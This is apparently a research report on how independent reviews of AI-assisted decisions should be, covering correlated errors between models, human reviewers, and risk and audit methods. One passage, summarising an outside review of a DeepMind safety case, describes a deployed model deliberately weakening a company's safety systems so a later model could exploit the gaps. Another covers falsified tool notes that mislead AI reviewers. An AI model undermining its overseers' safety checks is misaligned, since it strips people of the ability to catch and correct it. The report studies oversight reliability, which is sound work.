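chance of a second failure = a + (1 − a)·k,

where a is the degree of dependence. For a second reviewer, a failure is a missed error, so the conditional catch rate d is (1 − a)·(1 − k). The table applies this to a reviewer who misses 10% of errors when working independently and to one who misses 30%.

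| Dependence | a | Second miss, k = 0.1 | Second miss, k = 0.3 | d, k = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0% | 0.100 | 0.300 | 0.70 |
| Low | 5% | 0.145 | 0.335 | 0.67 |
| Moderate | 14.3% | 0.229 | 0.400 | 0.60 |
| High | 50% | 0.550 | 0.650 | 0.35 |
| Complete | 100% | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.00 |

Better reviewers, like better sensors, can reduce missed errors only so far. Under high dependence, even a reviewer who would miss nothing when working independently would miss half of the errors that got past the first check. Once dependence is that strong, an organisation gains more by making the reviewer more independent than by making him more skilled.

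Yang and Park note that the handbook assigned these percentages without a documented technical basis and recommended revising them as data came in, yet analysts have used them unchanged for more than forty years. They tried to revise the percentages using data from student operators who started up a simulated nuclear reactor. For eight pairs of actions, they estimate degrees of dependence from 20% to 100%, all above THERP's moderate level.

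Those estimates are very rough, because each pair rests on one or two joint failures among 12 to 16 students, and k is an assumed value of 0.001. All eight pairs had at least one joint failure, so if pairs with none were left out, the list makes dependence look stronger than it is. The same student also carried out both actions, whereas a second reviewer is a different person. A more suggestive finding is that dependence was 26 percentage points lower when the two actions used different areas of the control display, after the researchers allowed for five other factors. This result is preliminary, but it fits the idea that a second reviewer should look at different material from the first.

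### What dependence an AI summary might deserve

Applying THERP to document review is only an analogy, because its dependence levels describe power plant operators and no experiment has fitted them to people who read AI output. Still, an organisation that uses the analogy has to write down how much independence it is claiming.

If an officer reads the AI's summary and then checks the report, her check should be rated at least high dependence for any fault the summary leaves out. This is because the check follows soon after the summary, serves the same purpose, and has been influenced by it. If she never opens the transcripts, dependence is complete for a fault that appears only there. A rating of low or no dependence might seem right for a colleague who starts from the transcripts and never sees the summary.

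Yet the figures in the previous section suggest that even this colleague is less independent than he looks. In the example with easy and hard cases, an unassisted reviewer with the same strengths as assisted review caught 89.5% of evenly planted errors but only 42% of escapes. That is a dependence of 53%, slightly above THERP's "high" level, even though the two checks had only the difficulty of the cases in common. In the knee data, the radiologists' unaided answers were right 76% of the time overall but only 9% of the time when the final answer was wrong, a dependence of 88%. A fresh reviewer would probably do better than those radiologists, whose earlier answers fed into their final ones. An organisation without its own measurements should still probably assume high dependence for a careful unassisted reviewer, and claim a lower level only when tests with planted errors support it.

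The level of dependence matters most for mid-sized losses. With the costs from the earlier cost-benefit test and a loss of $200,000 per wrong acceptance, a review pays only if d is above about 0.42. If the reviewer misses 30% of errors on his own, the review would be worth its cost under moderate dependence (d = 0.60) but not under high dependence (d = 0.35). At a loss of $1 million, it is worth its cost under both, so the company could start the review without settling which level applies.

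In the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's newer IDHEAS dependency model, analysts first ask how one human failure changes the situation for the next task. They then work out which conditions of that task it affects and recalculate the chance of failure from the changed conditions, rather than choosing a level by feel. For the officer, the first failure would be the summary's omission, which changes which transcripts she thinks are worth opening and so lowers her chance of seeing the bug. Unlike a label of "high dependence", this analysis identifies a specific problem that the company can address, for example by choosing the transcripts at random.

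### Tiers that rank risks in the wrong order

Many organisations assign tiers with a risk matrix, a grid of likelihood against severity in which each cell has a priority. IEEE 1012 illustrates its integrity levels with such a grid. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox showed mathematically that a matrix can rate a smaller risk above a larger one.

One of his examples carries over easily to oversight decisions. Suppose the chance that a decision is wrong and the resulting loss in millions of dollars both lie between 0 and 1, and the matrix divides each scale at 0.5. A decision rates high if both numbers are above 0.5, medium if one is, and low if neither is. Suppose also that decisions with larger potential losses are less likely to be wrong, so that the two numbers always add up to 0.75. A decision with a 38% chance of losing $370,000 then rates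 low, although its expected loss is about $141,000. One with a 5% chance of losing $700,000 rates medium, with an expected loss of $35,000. Under these assumptions, every decision that rates low has a larger expected loss than every decision that rates medium, so a company that reviewed the medium ones first would do worse than one that chose at random.

This pattern, in which likelihood falls as severity rises, is quite plausible in oversight. Teams usually prepare a model release more carefully than a routine software change, so the more serious decision is less likely to contain an error. Cox also calculated that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of risks, because many different risks fall in the same cell or in cells whose ranges overlap.

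Defenders of matrices reply that much of this comes from bad scales. If each step on both scales stands for a tenfold increase, and the score is the sum of the two steps, a lower-scoring risk can exceed a higher-scoring one only when their scores differ by one, and then by less than a factor of ten. Defenders add that a matrix is meant for a first sorting, often by people who have no reliable numbers, and that it makes them discuss likelihood and severity separately. In his 2015 recommendations on the design of risk matrices, Nijs Jan Duijm keeps the matrix but proposes a diagram with continuous scales wherever people can reasonably put numbers on both likelihood and severity.

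The reply supports using the matrix to separate trivial decisions from grave ones. It is less convincing when reviewers' hours are scarce, because a tenfold difference in the loss can determine whether almost any competent reviewer is worth assigning or almost none is, as in the earlier cost-benefit example. The company can therefore use a matrix to choose which cases deserve a closer look, but within the middle tiers it should estimate p, d and L, even crudely, before assigning reviewers.

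### Letting the evidence set the workload

Fixed tiers set the amount of checking before anyone has looked at the work. Election officials can instead use a risk-limiting audit, in which people examine paper ballots by hand until they have strong evidence that the machine count gave the right winner. If the evidence never gets strong enough, they count every ballot.

Suppose the machines report that one of two candidates won by 55% to 45%. The auditors start with a score of 1 and draw ballots at random. They multiply the score by 1.1 (55% divided by 50%) for each ballot for the reported winner, and by 0.9 for each ballot for the reported loser. They may stop when the score reaches 10. If the reported winner did not win, the chance that they stop before a full hand count is at most 10%, and this limit gives the audit its name. Officials who want a limit of 5% wait until the score reaches 20.

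Mark Lindeman, Philip Stark and Vincent Yates, who published this method in 2012 as BRAVO, put the average sample for such a result at about 470 ballots if the reported shares are right. The sample size depends heavily on the margin and hardly at all on the size of the electorate. At 52% to 48%, the same formula gives an average of about 2,900. The audit therefore takes few hours when the result is clear and many when it is close. If the ballots don't match the machine count, the audit expands without anyone having to reassign the election to a higher tier.

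A company could use the same arithmetic on its accepted evaluation reports, for example to test whether fewer than 4% of them are wrong. It would draw reports at random, multiply a score by 0.99/0.96 for each sound report and by 0.01/0.04 for each wrong one, and stop when the score reaches 10. These multipliers compare an error rate of 1% with one of 4%. If every report is sound, the company can stop after 75. Each wrong report adds about 45 more, so the amount of review increases with the error rate.

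The method's weak point is that an unassisted reviewer can read a flawed report and find nothing wrong, whereas two people who examine the same paper ballot nearly always agree on what it shows. If the reviewer catches only 30% of the flaws, a true error rate of 4% will look like 1.2%, and the audit will eventually clear a process that it should have failed. The method therefore suits decisions that are easy to verify. For other decisions, the company has to estimate the catch rate first and tighten the test to match. At a catch rate of 30%, the audit would have to show that visible errors are below 1.2%, not 4%.

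An audit also protects the total rather than each case. A few misread ballots do no harm unless they change the election's outcome. But one wrongly released model can do serious harm, however good the company's decisions are on average, so a few grave decisions still need a fixed rule that sends them all to review.

### What carries over to AI, and what does not

A recent outside review gives an idea of how much work the top grade of independence takes for an AI system. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examined an argument by Google DeepMind that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the ability to cause severe harm by covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. Six people from outside the company each spent about a day a week on it for three months, or four person-months altogether. As a judgment-first step between humans, each of them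 read the argument alone and noted concerns before the group started its structured analysis.

The reviewers wanted the rigour of the argument to match the danger, which they rated by severity, exposure and controllability, as the car industry does. DeepMind had not published such a rating, so the reviewers made their own, which pointed towards high criticality. They took severe harm to mean an incident with losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties. Under IEC 61508, harm of that size would probably require checking by an independent organisation. Four person-months of review at $150 an hour cost roughly $100,000, so leaving false alarms aside, the review pays for itself if it has more than a one in 10,000 chance of preventing a $1 billion loss.

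The review also found an error that repeating DeepMind's stealth tests would not have exposed. DeepMind's argument assumed that a model could cause severe harm only if it was as stealthy as the most skilled humans. The reviewers responded with two accidents that involved no stealth. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers, and in 2012, a bad software deployment cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million in 45 minutes.

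The reviewers could not establish whether DeepMind had used the argument when deciding to deploy the model. IEC 61508 requires the assessment to take place before the hazard arises and to end in a recommendation. Companies that adopt the standards' rules on independence should also adopt their rules on timing, because a review that comes too late to change a decision can at best improve the next argument.

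The standards are weakest on errors that don't depend on who employs the checker. Moving reviewers to another department or company protects them from their boss's wishes and the project's habits. This was a reasonable way to get different judgments as long as different organisations also used different methods. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* argues that separate organisations can no longer be assumed to do so. Two organisations can meet IEEE 1012's requirements for technical, managerial and financial independence but still license the same AI model and share its blind spots.

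The standards only partly deal with this problem. IEC 61508 requires an assessment of any tools that people use in design or assessment. The annex on independence in IEEE 1012 calls for checkers to use their own analysis tools, or to test shared ones for errors that could hide faults in the product. An AI model that summarises evidence for both sides is a shared tool, so a careful organisation would have to test it or replace it. But these clauses were written when tools were compilers and simulators, whose errors engineers could look for with known test cases. They also don't help when the two sides use models with different names that learned from much of the same data.

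*Builder, Defender, Breaker* divides that overlap into six things two AI-assisted roles can share: training data, model ancestry, training procedure and vendor, surrounding software and prompts, method of checking, and the standard they check against. Switching vendors changes the training procedure and part of the model ancestry. The training data usually still overlap, and changing models won't reveal a fault in a specification that both roles check against. The paper presents no test yet of its central claim that AI builders, defenders and testers with a common origin fail together, so it gives a reason to measure the overlap in each pair but no basis for predicting its size.

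Suppose the officer's company hires an outside firm to review its evaluation reports. The firm has its own managers, a fixed budget and staff who have never met the release team, so it meets IEC 61508's highest grade of independence. Its analysts begin each job by having an AI model summarise the transcripts, and the officer's tool runs on the same model. If the model misses failed tool calls, both summaries leave out the bug, and the company has paid for a second review that repeats the first one's mistake. A colleague from the next office who opened ten transcripts at random would have cost less and would probably have seen one that the bug had spoiled. A contract for outside review should therefore list the AI tools each side uses and when its staff see their output.

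## What tests of AI models show about shared errors and about judging AI systems

The outside firm in that example repeated the company's mistake because both used the same AI model, so the obvious remedy is to use a different one. A second model could read all 2,000 transcripts overnight for far less than an expert charges. Whether it could also replace the colleague's unassisted review depends on how many of the first model's errors it repeats.

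### How to measure agreement on mistakes

Two accurate models agree most of the time simply because both are usually right. If each answers 90% of questions correctly and they fail independently, both are right on 81% and both are wrong on 1%, so a raw agreement rate of 82% shows nothing about shared errors. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, correct for this with a measure called chance adjusted probabilistic agreement, or CAPA:

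CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement).

A value of 0 means two models agree as often as independent models of the same accuracy would, and 1 means they always agree.

Suppose two models each answer 80% of a set of four-option questions correctly. By chance, both would be right on 64% of the questions and both wrong on 4%. When both were wrong, they would pick the same one of the three wrong options a third of the time, which adds 1.3 percentage points and brings chance agreement to 65.3%. If the models actually agree on 80% of the questions, CAPA is (80 − 65.3) ÷ (100 − 65.3), or about 0.42.

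An older measure, error consistency, records only whether each model was right or wrong, so it treats two different wrong answers as agreement, while CAPA treats them as disagreement. CAPA suits oversight better because when two tools give different wrong answers, the officer can at least see that something needs checking. CAPA can also use the probability a model gives each option, not just its top choice, so models that put 51% and 49% on the same option count as nearly identical.

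CAPA has two weaknesses. Tieman and Markou (2026) point out in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* that it counts agreement on right answers too, although a second checker matters only when the first one fails. (If each model's accuracy stays fixed, shared right answers and shared failures rise together, because every extra question that both models get right leaves one more that both get wrong.) CAPA also assumes that a model that errs is equally likely to pick any wrong option. If one wrong option is especially tempting, some of the excess agreement comes from the question rather than from similarity between the models. This distinction matters for explaining the overlap, but the company misses the same errors either way.

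### Whether better models fail more alike

Goel and colleagues calculated CAPA for 130 models on two sets of hard questions. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models from other developers in the same group. The more accurate the models were, the more similar their mistakes became, and the difficulty of the questions explained little of the trend. This is worrying because, as models improve, people find it harder to spot their mistakes and rely more on AI checks, just as those checks become less independent.

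*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) supports this with different data. Among 349 models on one public leaderboard, two models that were both wrong gave the same answer 42% of the time on average. Among 71 models on another leaderboard, they did so 60% of the time. Both rates are at least roughly double what chance would give. Here too, the more accurate models had more errors in common.

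Tieman and Markou tested 38 models, including much newer ones, on ten sets of questions. They looked only at cases where at least one model in a pair was wrong, and they allowed for tempting wrong options by checking how often the other 36 models chose them. Shared wrong answers were still more common than chance would predict. They could also predict which pairs would overlap least by collecting open-ended writing from each model and using a file-compression program to estimate how much structure two models' texts had in common. The excess agreement on wrong answers was 0.167 for the most similar pairs and 0.086 for the most different, on a scale like CAPA's. A company that chose its second model this way might roughly halve the excess agreement, though nobody has yet tested whether such pairs work better together.

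Other recent results are evidence against the idea that better models fail more alike. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, found that programs by stronger models failed on more distinctive inputs. On a scale where 0 means independence, one pair that included the strongest model scored 0.80, while a pair of weak models scored 2.40. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) compared ten models on 62 tasks. The average correlation between models' deviations was 0.90 among the weaker models, but the correlation was only 0.12 between the two best, versions of Claude and Gemini.

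That last figure concerns a single pair on a small set of tasks, so it is weak evidence. However, Goel and colleagues' trend comes from multiple-choice questions and from models released by early 2025. It is probably real for that kind of test, but it may not hold for current models or for open-ended work such as reading transcripts. The evidence that models' errors overlap is much stronger than the evidence about how that overlap is changing.

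### What a second model adds

In tests of AI-written software, shared errors limited how much voting helped. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, which counted the coincident failures mentioned earlier, also tested voting. Its 48 programs failed on an average of 387 inputs out of a million. When three programs voted on each answer, the average fell to 131. Much of the gain came from outvoting outliers, since one program had 10,469 failures, more than half of the total. The worst group of three still failed 419 times. Voting cannot remove an error that two of the three programs share, and many of the programs made the same geometrical mistake about the smallest circle around three points.

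Nogueira and colleagues tested twelve models on 224 programming problems. A single program was fully correct 88% of the time, and a vote among five raised this to 91%. That is only 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have given. A vote among three programs had already achieved 43%, so adding more barely changed the share. When all five came from the same model, the share dropped to 24%. Changing the prompt made almost no difference, even when it asked for unconventional solutions. An organisation that reruns its usual tool with instructions to be sceptical should therefore not count the result as a second opinion.

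A vote among models can even be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best model was right on 90.5%. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of them. The paper attributes the vote's shortfall to correlated errors, since models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. Part of the shortfall must also come from giving weak models the same vote as strong ones, contrary to the weighted voting rule in an earlier section.

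Confidence doesn't reliably expose shared errors either. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) tested four models on 46 hard science questions, and all four were wrong on six of them. When models from different companies gave the same wrong answer, their confidence tended to be high. The sample is too small to show that models share answers more often than chance would predict, but the result is a reason not to treat confident agreement as proof that an answer is right.

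The company can investigate whenever the second model flags a problem, as it would with the colleague, instead of holding a vote. Suppose running the model on a report costs $20, and the other costs are the same as in the original cost-benefit example. The model then has to catch only about one escape in ninety to be worth running, or one in eight if each false alarm costs $25,000. A second model is so cheap that it usually makes sense to run it before any unassisted review. To replace the colleague, though, it would also have to catch most of what he would have caught.

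### Whether human errors overlap less

Human checkers do not automatically make independent errors either. In a 1986 experiment that *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* repeated with AI, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programmers at two universities write the same program without contacting each other. The programs failed together far more often than they would have if their errors were independent. One argument is that if human experts share blind spots, there is little reason to pay for a human expert when a second model is available.

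But the colleague's job is to check a machine. He could have the same blind spots as every other expert in his field and still be useful, as long as the machine has different ones. His usefulness depends on how much human and AI errors overlap, which several studies have now measured.

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) reports the most relevant test. It used 3,957 items that resemble oversight work, such as spotting unsafe plans by AI agents or lies by AI models. Groups of three people recruited online, working without AI help, were right by vote on 62.5% of the items, while Anthropic's model Sonnet was right on 65.3%. The errors of people and models had a correlation of 0.41, and those of Sonnet and Google's Gemini had a correlation of 0.60, where 0 means no relation and 1 means complete overlap.

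The unaided groups were right on 37% of the items that Sonnet got wrong. The two models' accuracies and the 0.60 correlation imply that Gemini would have been right on roughly a quarter of them. So people were a somewhat better second check, but three people cost much more than one model.

The 37% doesn't estimate d, because it covers all of the AI's errors, not only those that got past an officer using the AI, and because it comes from three online workers voting together, whereas the colleague is one expert. The groups did worse than Sonnet on 15.5% of all items and better on 12.7%, so replacing Sonnet's answers with theirs would have lowered accuracy. Shi and colleagues tried 260 set-ups that chose between the human and the AI answer, mostly by confidence. Even with the best rule for each, the set-ups averaged 0.3 percentage points below the better of the two sources. An unaided reviewer's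 disagreement is therefore more useful as a reason to investigate than as a verdict, even when his errors differ from the AI's.

Seeing the AI's answers first seems to remove the advantage. People who saw three candidate answers from Sonnet before choosing were right on only 21% of the items Sonnet got wrong, probably fewer than a second model would have gotten right. The study did not isolate the cause of this drop, but its size suggests that a company shouldn't assume that any human in the process will make different errors from the AI.

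Other fields mostly show the same pattern.

- On 999 images that might be fake legal evidence, *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026) found correlations of 0.26 to 0.34 between people and models, and 0.66 to 0.84 between models.
- A 2025 comparison on 2,133 medical cases, which *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) summarises, found that physicians' errors differed more from the models' than the models' errors did from each other.
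- In *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026), experts and a pair of AI models judged 89 pitches for management research. The experts' majority was right on 42% of all the pitches and on 39% of those the AI got wrong, so the two sets of errors were almost independent. But the AI was right on 63%, which makes the experts a weak check despite their independence.

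Results from forecasting are more mixed. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three AI models on 568 questions, compared with the 0.1 to 0.3 typical among human forecasters. This suggests that combining two people's forecasts helps more than combining two models' forecasts. However, *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) found that human and AI forecasting errors were also positively correlated, and quite strongly on one widely used set of questions. Changing the model's instructions to make it err differently from people turned the correlation negative in only one of twelve attempts.

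The difference between a person and a second model therefore depends on the task. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* proposes that each hospital measure the overlap in errors on its own cases before it adopts a model, and the same advice suits an AI company. If the second model in the cost-benefit example removed a quarter of the escapes, the colleague's break-even catch rate would rise only from 8.5% to about 11%. He could easily still be worth having, but the company would need to measure his catch rate on errors that both models had missed. None of these studies reports that rate for experts who review AI evaluations.

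### Decisions about AI systems

The discussion so far applies to decisions on any subject. Decisions about AI systems might need separate treatment because the assisting AI learned from the same data as the model under review, because it rates models like itself too generously, or because the decision is partly about its own reliability.

The evidence is strongest for shared training. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge free-text answers by 39 models as right or wrong, without an answer key. Judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, with an average correlation of 0.84. Accuracy explains part of this, but the correlations still ranged from 0.35 to 0.65 after the researchers controlled for it. One judge from the Qwen family marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a larger Llama model's, although the Llama model had done better on the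 multiple-choice version, by 51% to 41%.

This can happen without favouritism, because a judge without an answer key has to rely on what it would have answered itself, and so accepts wrong answers that it would also have given. Much the same would happen if a model reviewed software written by a closely related model. Shared training therefore falls under the shared-errors criterion, and is a reason to check how closely any AI assistant is related to whatever produced the work.

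*Who Judges Matters* (2026) traces the claim that AI judges favour their own kind to work from 2023 and 2024, which reported that models gave higher marks to text they had written themselves. Some early tests did not check whether that text was better. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) re-ran four of the best-known studies with a control group of matched answers. On average, 89.6% of the apparent self-preference came from judges being unsure which answer was better, and half of the results were no longer statistically significant.

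Some self-preference remains under closer testing. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) compares how a judge ranks its own medical answer with how outside judges rank the same answer, so the quality of the answer cannot explain the gap. All the judges ranked their own answers more favourably than the outside judges did, and they favoured answers from their model family by about the same amount. Telling the judges who had written each answer reduced the bias by about 8%, so hiding the names is not much of a safeguard. The method can't separate favouritism from shared beliefs, because a judge with a mistaken belief will include it in its answer and then rate it as correct. A company should avoid assessing a model with others from the same family, but self-preference adds little to the case for special treatment once shared errors have been counted.

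The remaining reason concerns the reviewer's tools. As mentioned earlier, Anthropic used Opus 4.6 to debug the system that evaluated it, which shows that a model can produce part of the evidence about itself. A second AI that reads the resulting logs has to decide whether to believe them. Liu and Gao (2026) tested a similar situation in *Trusting the Tool*. They asked AI models to look for security flaws in code and attached notes from an analysis program, some of which they had falsified. A false note that a safety check was present lowered the detection of real flaws by up to 19 percentage points. A false note that a check was missing never significantly lowered accuracy, apparently because the models looked for the check and found it.

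The notes came from ordinary analysis software, so applying this result to AI evaluations takes some extrapolation. But a log entry that records every tool call as successful is also an assurance, and it could hide a fault like the bug in the officer's report. Telling the models to treat the notes as unproven did not reliably help. When the models checked each note in a separate step, one model's accuracy rose by 12 points in cases where the assurances were false, while a second model's smaller gain could have been chance. An unassisted reviewer who trusts the log has the same problem, and can avoid it only by going back to the raw transcripts.

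A faulty tool matters more when the decision determines which tools later reviewers will use. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* describes how a model already in use inside a company could weaken the company's safety systems, either deliberately or because staff came to rely on it too much. A later model could then exploit the gaps. Mistakenly approving such a model lowers the catch rate of every check that depends on it, and this harm is easy to leave out of L. This is the best argument for treating some decisions about AI systems separately, though it rests on reasoning about how harm could occur, not on recorded cases.

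The same review gives a reason not to trust people too much. DeepMind based its assumption about stealth on the claim that humans under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. It said threat modelling and examples supported this claim, but the reviewers found only a short passage saying that companies' oversight of their employees had been good enough in the past. A rule that reserves decisions about AI for people rests on a similar assumption unless someone tests how many planted flaws those people catch.

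"Decisions about AI systems" is also too broad a category. In Shi and colleagues' data, unaided people corrected a relatively large share of the AI's errors on tasks about deceptive models, but on questions about bias and fairness the AI was often right where they were wrong. A company might therefore apply the ordinary cost-benefit test to a report on a narrow product that nobody uses for oversight. But if it plans to make the newly evaluated model the officer's next review tool, an error in the report could affect everything she approves afterwards, so the colleague should read the transcripts himself before the switch.

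## What experiments show about reviewers with and without AI

To find out whether the officer's colleague should see the AI's output, a company could give similar cases to people who have it and people who don't, then compare their answers. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, pooled 106 experiments of this kind. People usually did better with an AI's help than without it, but on average a person with an AI did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The losses came mainly in decision tasks, and in tasks where the AI alone was better than the person. An average over so many tasks is little help in deciding which cases to give to whom, but some newer experiments address that directly.

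### A trial with 227 radiologists

In the radiology experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, radiologists saw a patient's chest X-ray along with an AI algorithm's predictions, the patient's clinical history, both or neither. The history consisted of the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. The algorithm was trained on about 224,000 X-rays but used no clinical histories, so the radiologists sometimes had information that the algorithm lacked.

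The cases came from 324 past patients, and the main analysis covers two diagnoses. Airspace opacity is a cloudy area in the lungs that may be fluid, pus or blood. Cardiomediastinal abnormality is something unusual in the heart or the middle of the chest. For each diagnosis, the radiologists gave a probability and could recommend treatment or follow-up. The researchers measured error as the gap between that probability and the panel's verdict, so a radiologist who gives a 30% probability to a disease the panel considers absent has an error of 0.3. The average error was 0.22.

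The researchers divided the radiologists into three groups because each simple design has a weakness. In the first group, 159 radiologists assessed 60 patients once each, 15 in each of the four conditions. In the second, 33 assessed the same 60 patients in all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings so that they would forget the cases. The remaining 35 assessed 50 patients without the AI and then again with it.

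Clinical history reduced the radiologists' average error by 4%. The AI's predictions had no significant effect on the error, although the radiologists clearly took them into account. When the predictions were shown, the average gap between the radiologists' probabilities and the AI's shrank by 18%, and the radiologists took 4% longer.

Radiologists who had seen the AI's prediction for a patient showed no sign of leaning towards it when they read the same patient again after a two-week gap. An organisation with few reviewers can therefore probably count a reviewer of routine cases as unassisted again after a couple of weeks. But an officer will remember a report on a major model for much longer than a radiologist remembers one X-ray out of 60, so a second review of that report should go to someone new.

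### Why the gains and losses cancelled out

The predictions helped when they showed with high confidence that a disease was absent, and did harm when they were uncertain. To find out why, Agarwal and colleagues estimated how much weight the radiologists gave to each source. Someone who correctly combined two independent pieces of evidence would give each a weight of 1. The radiologists gave 0.88 to their own reading and only 0.26 to the algorithm's prediction, a pattern called automation neglect. In the model that fitted best, they also ignored the overlap between the two. This error, called signal dependence neglect, does more damage than it might seem to.

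Suppose that 20% of patients have a disease, and a radiologist who sees a suspicious shadow on an X-ray puts the probability at 60%. An algorithm predicts 35%. If she treats the prediction as independent evidence, she counts it in favour of the disease because it is above 20%, and with the weights above she raises her estimate to 64%. But if the algorithm normally gives about 60% to X-rays that look this suspicious, a prediction of 35% suggests that the shadow is less worrying than it looks, and she should lower her estimate.

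Telling her to trust the algorithm more would make this worse. If she gave both pieces of evidence full weight but still ignored the overlap, her estimate would reach 76%. Agarwal and colleagues prove that seeing an AI's prediction cannot harm the decisions of people whose only error is giving it too little weight, because their estimates always move in the right direction. Ignoring the overlap can move an estimate in the wrong direction.

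The researchers grouped the readings by how ignoring the overlap would affect the radiologist's estimate, then measured how the AI's prediction changed the error in each group.

| Effect of ignoring the overlap | Share of readings | Change in error with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Right direction, not too far | 25.1% | −0.095 |
| Right direction, possibly too far | 52.4% | +0.032 |
| Wrong direction | 22.5% | +0.042 |

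Weighted by their shares, these changes add up to an increase of only about 0.002, because a large gain in a quarter of the readings offset smaller losses in all the others.

It seems safer to conclude that the radiologists failed to account for the overlap between the AI's evidence and their own than that they distrusted the AI. When the researchers corrected for radiologists whose stated probabilities were systematically too high or too low, the two weights came out at 0.64 and 0.60, so most of the automation neglect disappeared. The version of their belief-updating model with signal dependence neglect still fitted far better than the alternatives. The researchers did not register this model in advance.

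About 48% of the radiologists improved with the AI's help, but a company can't use seniority to pick such people for assisted review. Agarwal and colleagues cite a later analysis in which neither experience nor unaided accuracy reliably predicted who would benefit, and a 2026 replication in which people with a more realistic view of their own accuracy gained more.

### Giving each case to a person or to the AI

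If the predictions help in some cases and harm in others, an organisation can choose case by case how the decision is made. Agarwal and colleagues compared three options at each level of the AI's prediction: the AI decides alone, a radiologist decides unaided, or a radiologist decides with the AI's prediction. They priced a radiologist's time at $10 per patient and the AI at nothing. They estimated from the radiologists' choices that a false alarm costs half as much as a missed disease. They then varied the dollar cost of a missed disease to see how the best division of cases changed.

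For airspace opacity, the AI should decide almost every case if a missed disease costs less than $100. As that cost increases, the share of cases that involve a radiologist rises to 51%, and in most of these the radiologist should work unaided. The other 49% stay with the AI even when a missed disease is extremely expensive, because a radiologist would not improve those decisions. Compared with sending every patient to an unaided radiologist, the most accurate division of cases results in fewer costly mistakes and saves $4.90 per patient.

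If the radiologists combined the evidence perfectly, and each missed disease cost $10,000, the AI would decide 21% of cases alone, radiologists with AI predictions would decide the rest, and no cases would go to unassisted review. Unassisted review is therefore useful in this experiment because people misuse the predictions, even though the predictions are informative. Training that corrected this mistake would weaken the case for unassisted review.

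Rajpurkar, one of the experiment's authors, and the cardiologist Eric Topol have proposed that hospitals separate the roles of people and AI. In one version, the AI gathers the relevant parts of the patient's record before a radiologist reads the images. In another, the radiologist reads first and the AI drafts the report. In a third, some cases go to the AI, some to a radiologist and some to both. Only the third resembles the policy that Agarwal and colleagues calculated. As an independent check, the first version has the same drawback as the officer's one-page summary.

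Dividing cases by the AI's confidence has a more serious weakness in oversight. In the officer's example, the tool scored a flawed report 9 out of 10. If people had been sent only the uncertain reports, this one would have been accepted without anyone reading it. The radiology researchers could compare the algorithm's confidence with the panel's verdicts on hundreds of patients. An AI company that produces a few dozen evaluation reports a year, and often never learns which were wrong, cannot test its tool's confidence in the same way. It would also have to send people a random sample of the confident cases, and treat all the most serious decisions as uncertain whatever the tool's score.

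### Fact-checkers who could look things up

A second experiment gave a different result for the uncertain cases. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, asked people recruited online to judge whether statements drawn from Wikipedia were true. Participants could search the web, but the AI predictions came from OpenAI's GPT-4o, a leading model in mid-2024, without internet access. The researchers adjusted the model's probabilities so that, for example, about 70% of the statements it rated 70% likely to be true were true.

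In the first stage, 1,501 people each judged 30 statements with the AI's prediction on screen. They were right 73.5% of the time, compared with 73.3% for the AI alone, but which did better depended on the AI's confidence. When its prediction was 50%, the AI did no better than chance, while people were right 62% of the time. When its prediction was below 33% or above 69%, people did worse than if they had copied the AI's answer. The best policy is therefore to let the AI decide the cases where it is confident and have people decide the rest with its prediction shown.

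The first stage also allowed the researchers to predict how accurate other policies would be.

| Policy | Predicted accuracy |
|---|---|
| People decide everything without AI predictions | 67.3% |
| AI decides everything | 73.3% |
| People decide everything with AI predictions | 73.5% |
| AI decides confident cases, people decide the rest without its predictions | 74.8% |
| AI decides confident cases, people decide the rest with its predictions | 75.1% |

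In the second stage, new participants tried the four policies in the table that involve people, plus a simplified one in which the AI gave one of only three signals. All five results came within 1.6 percentage points of their predicted values. The last two policies in the table were statistically indistinguishable, so showing the AI's prediction on uncertain statements helped very little, if at all.

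The two experiments agree on more than their recommendations suggest. In both, the AI should decide many of the cases it is confident about alone, and assisted review adds little once the cases are divided well between the AI and people. They differ on whether a person handling an uncertain case should see the AI's prediction. The person usually should not see it for X-rays, but for statements showing it is better by 0.3 points.

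The most likely reason is how much the person's evidence overlaps with the AI's. A radiologist and the algorithm work from the same image. The fact-checkers used outside sources for 64% of their answers, while GPT-4o had only what it had learned in training. The correlation between unaided people's judgments and the AI's was 0.20 for false statements and 0.13 for true ones. Treating the AI's prediction as separate evidence is therefore nearly correct for the fact-checker but a serious mistake for the radiologist. This explanation needs a direct test, because the two studies also differ in other ways, such as the participants' expertise.

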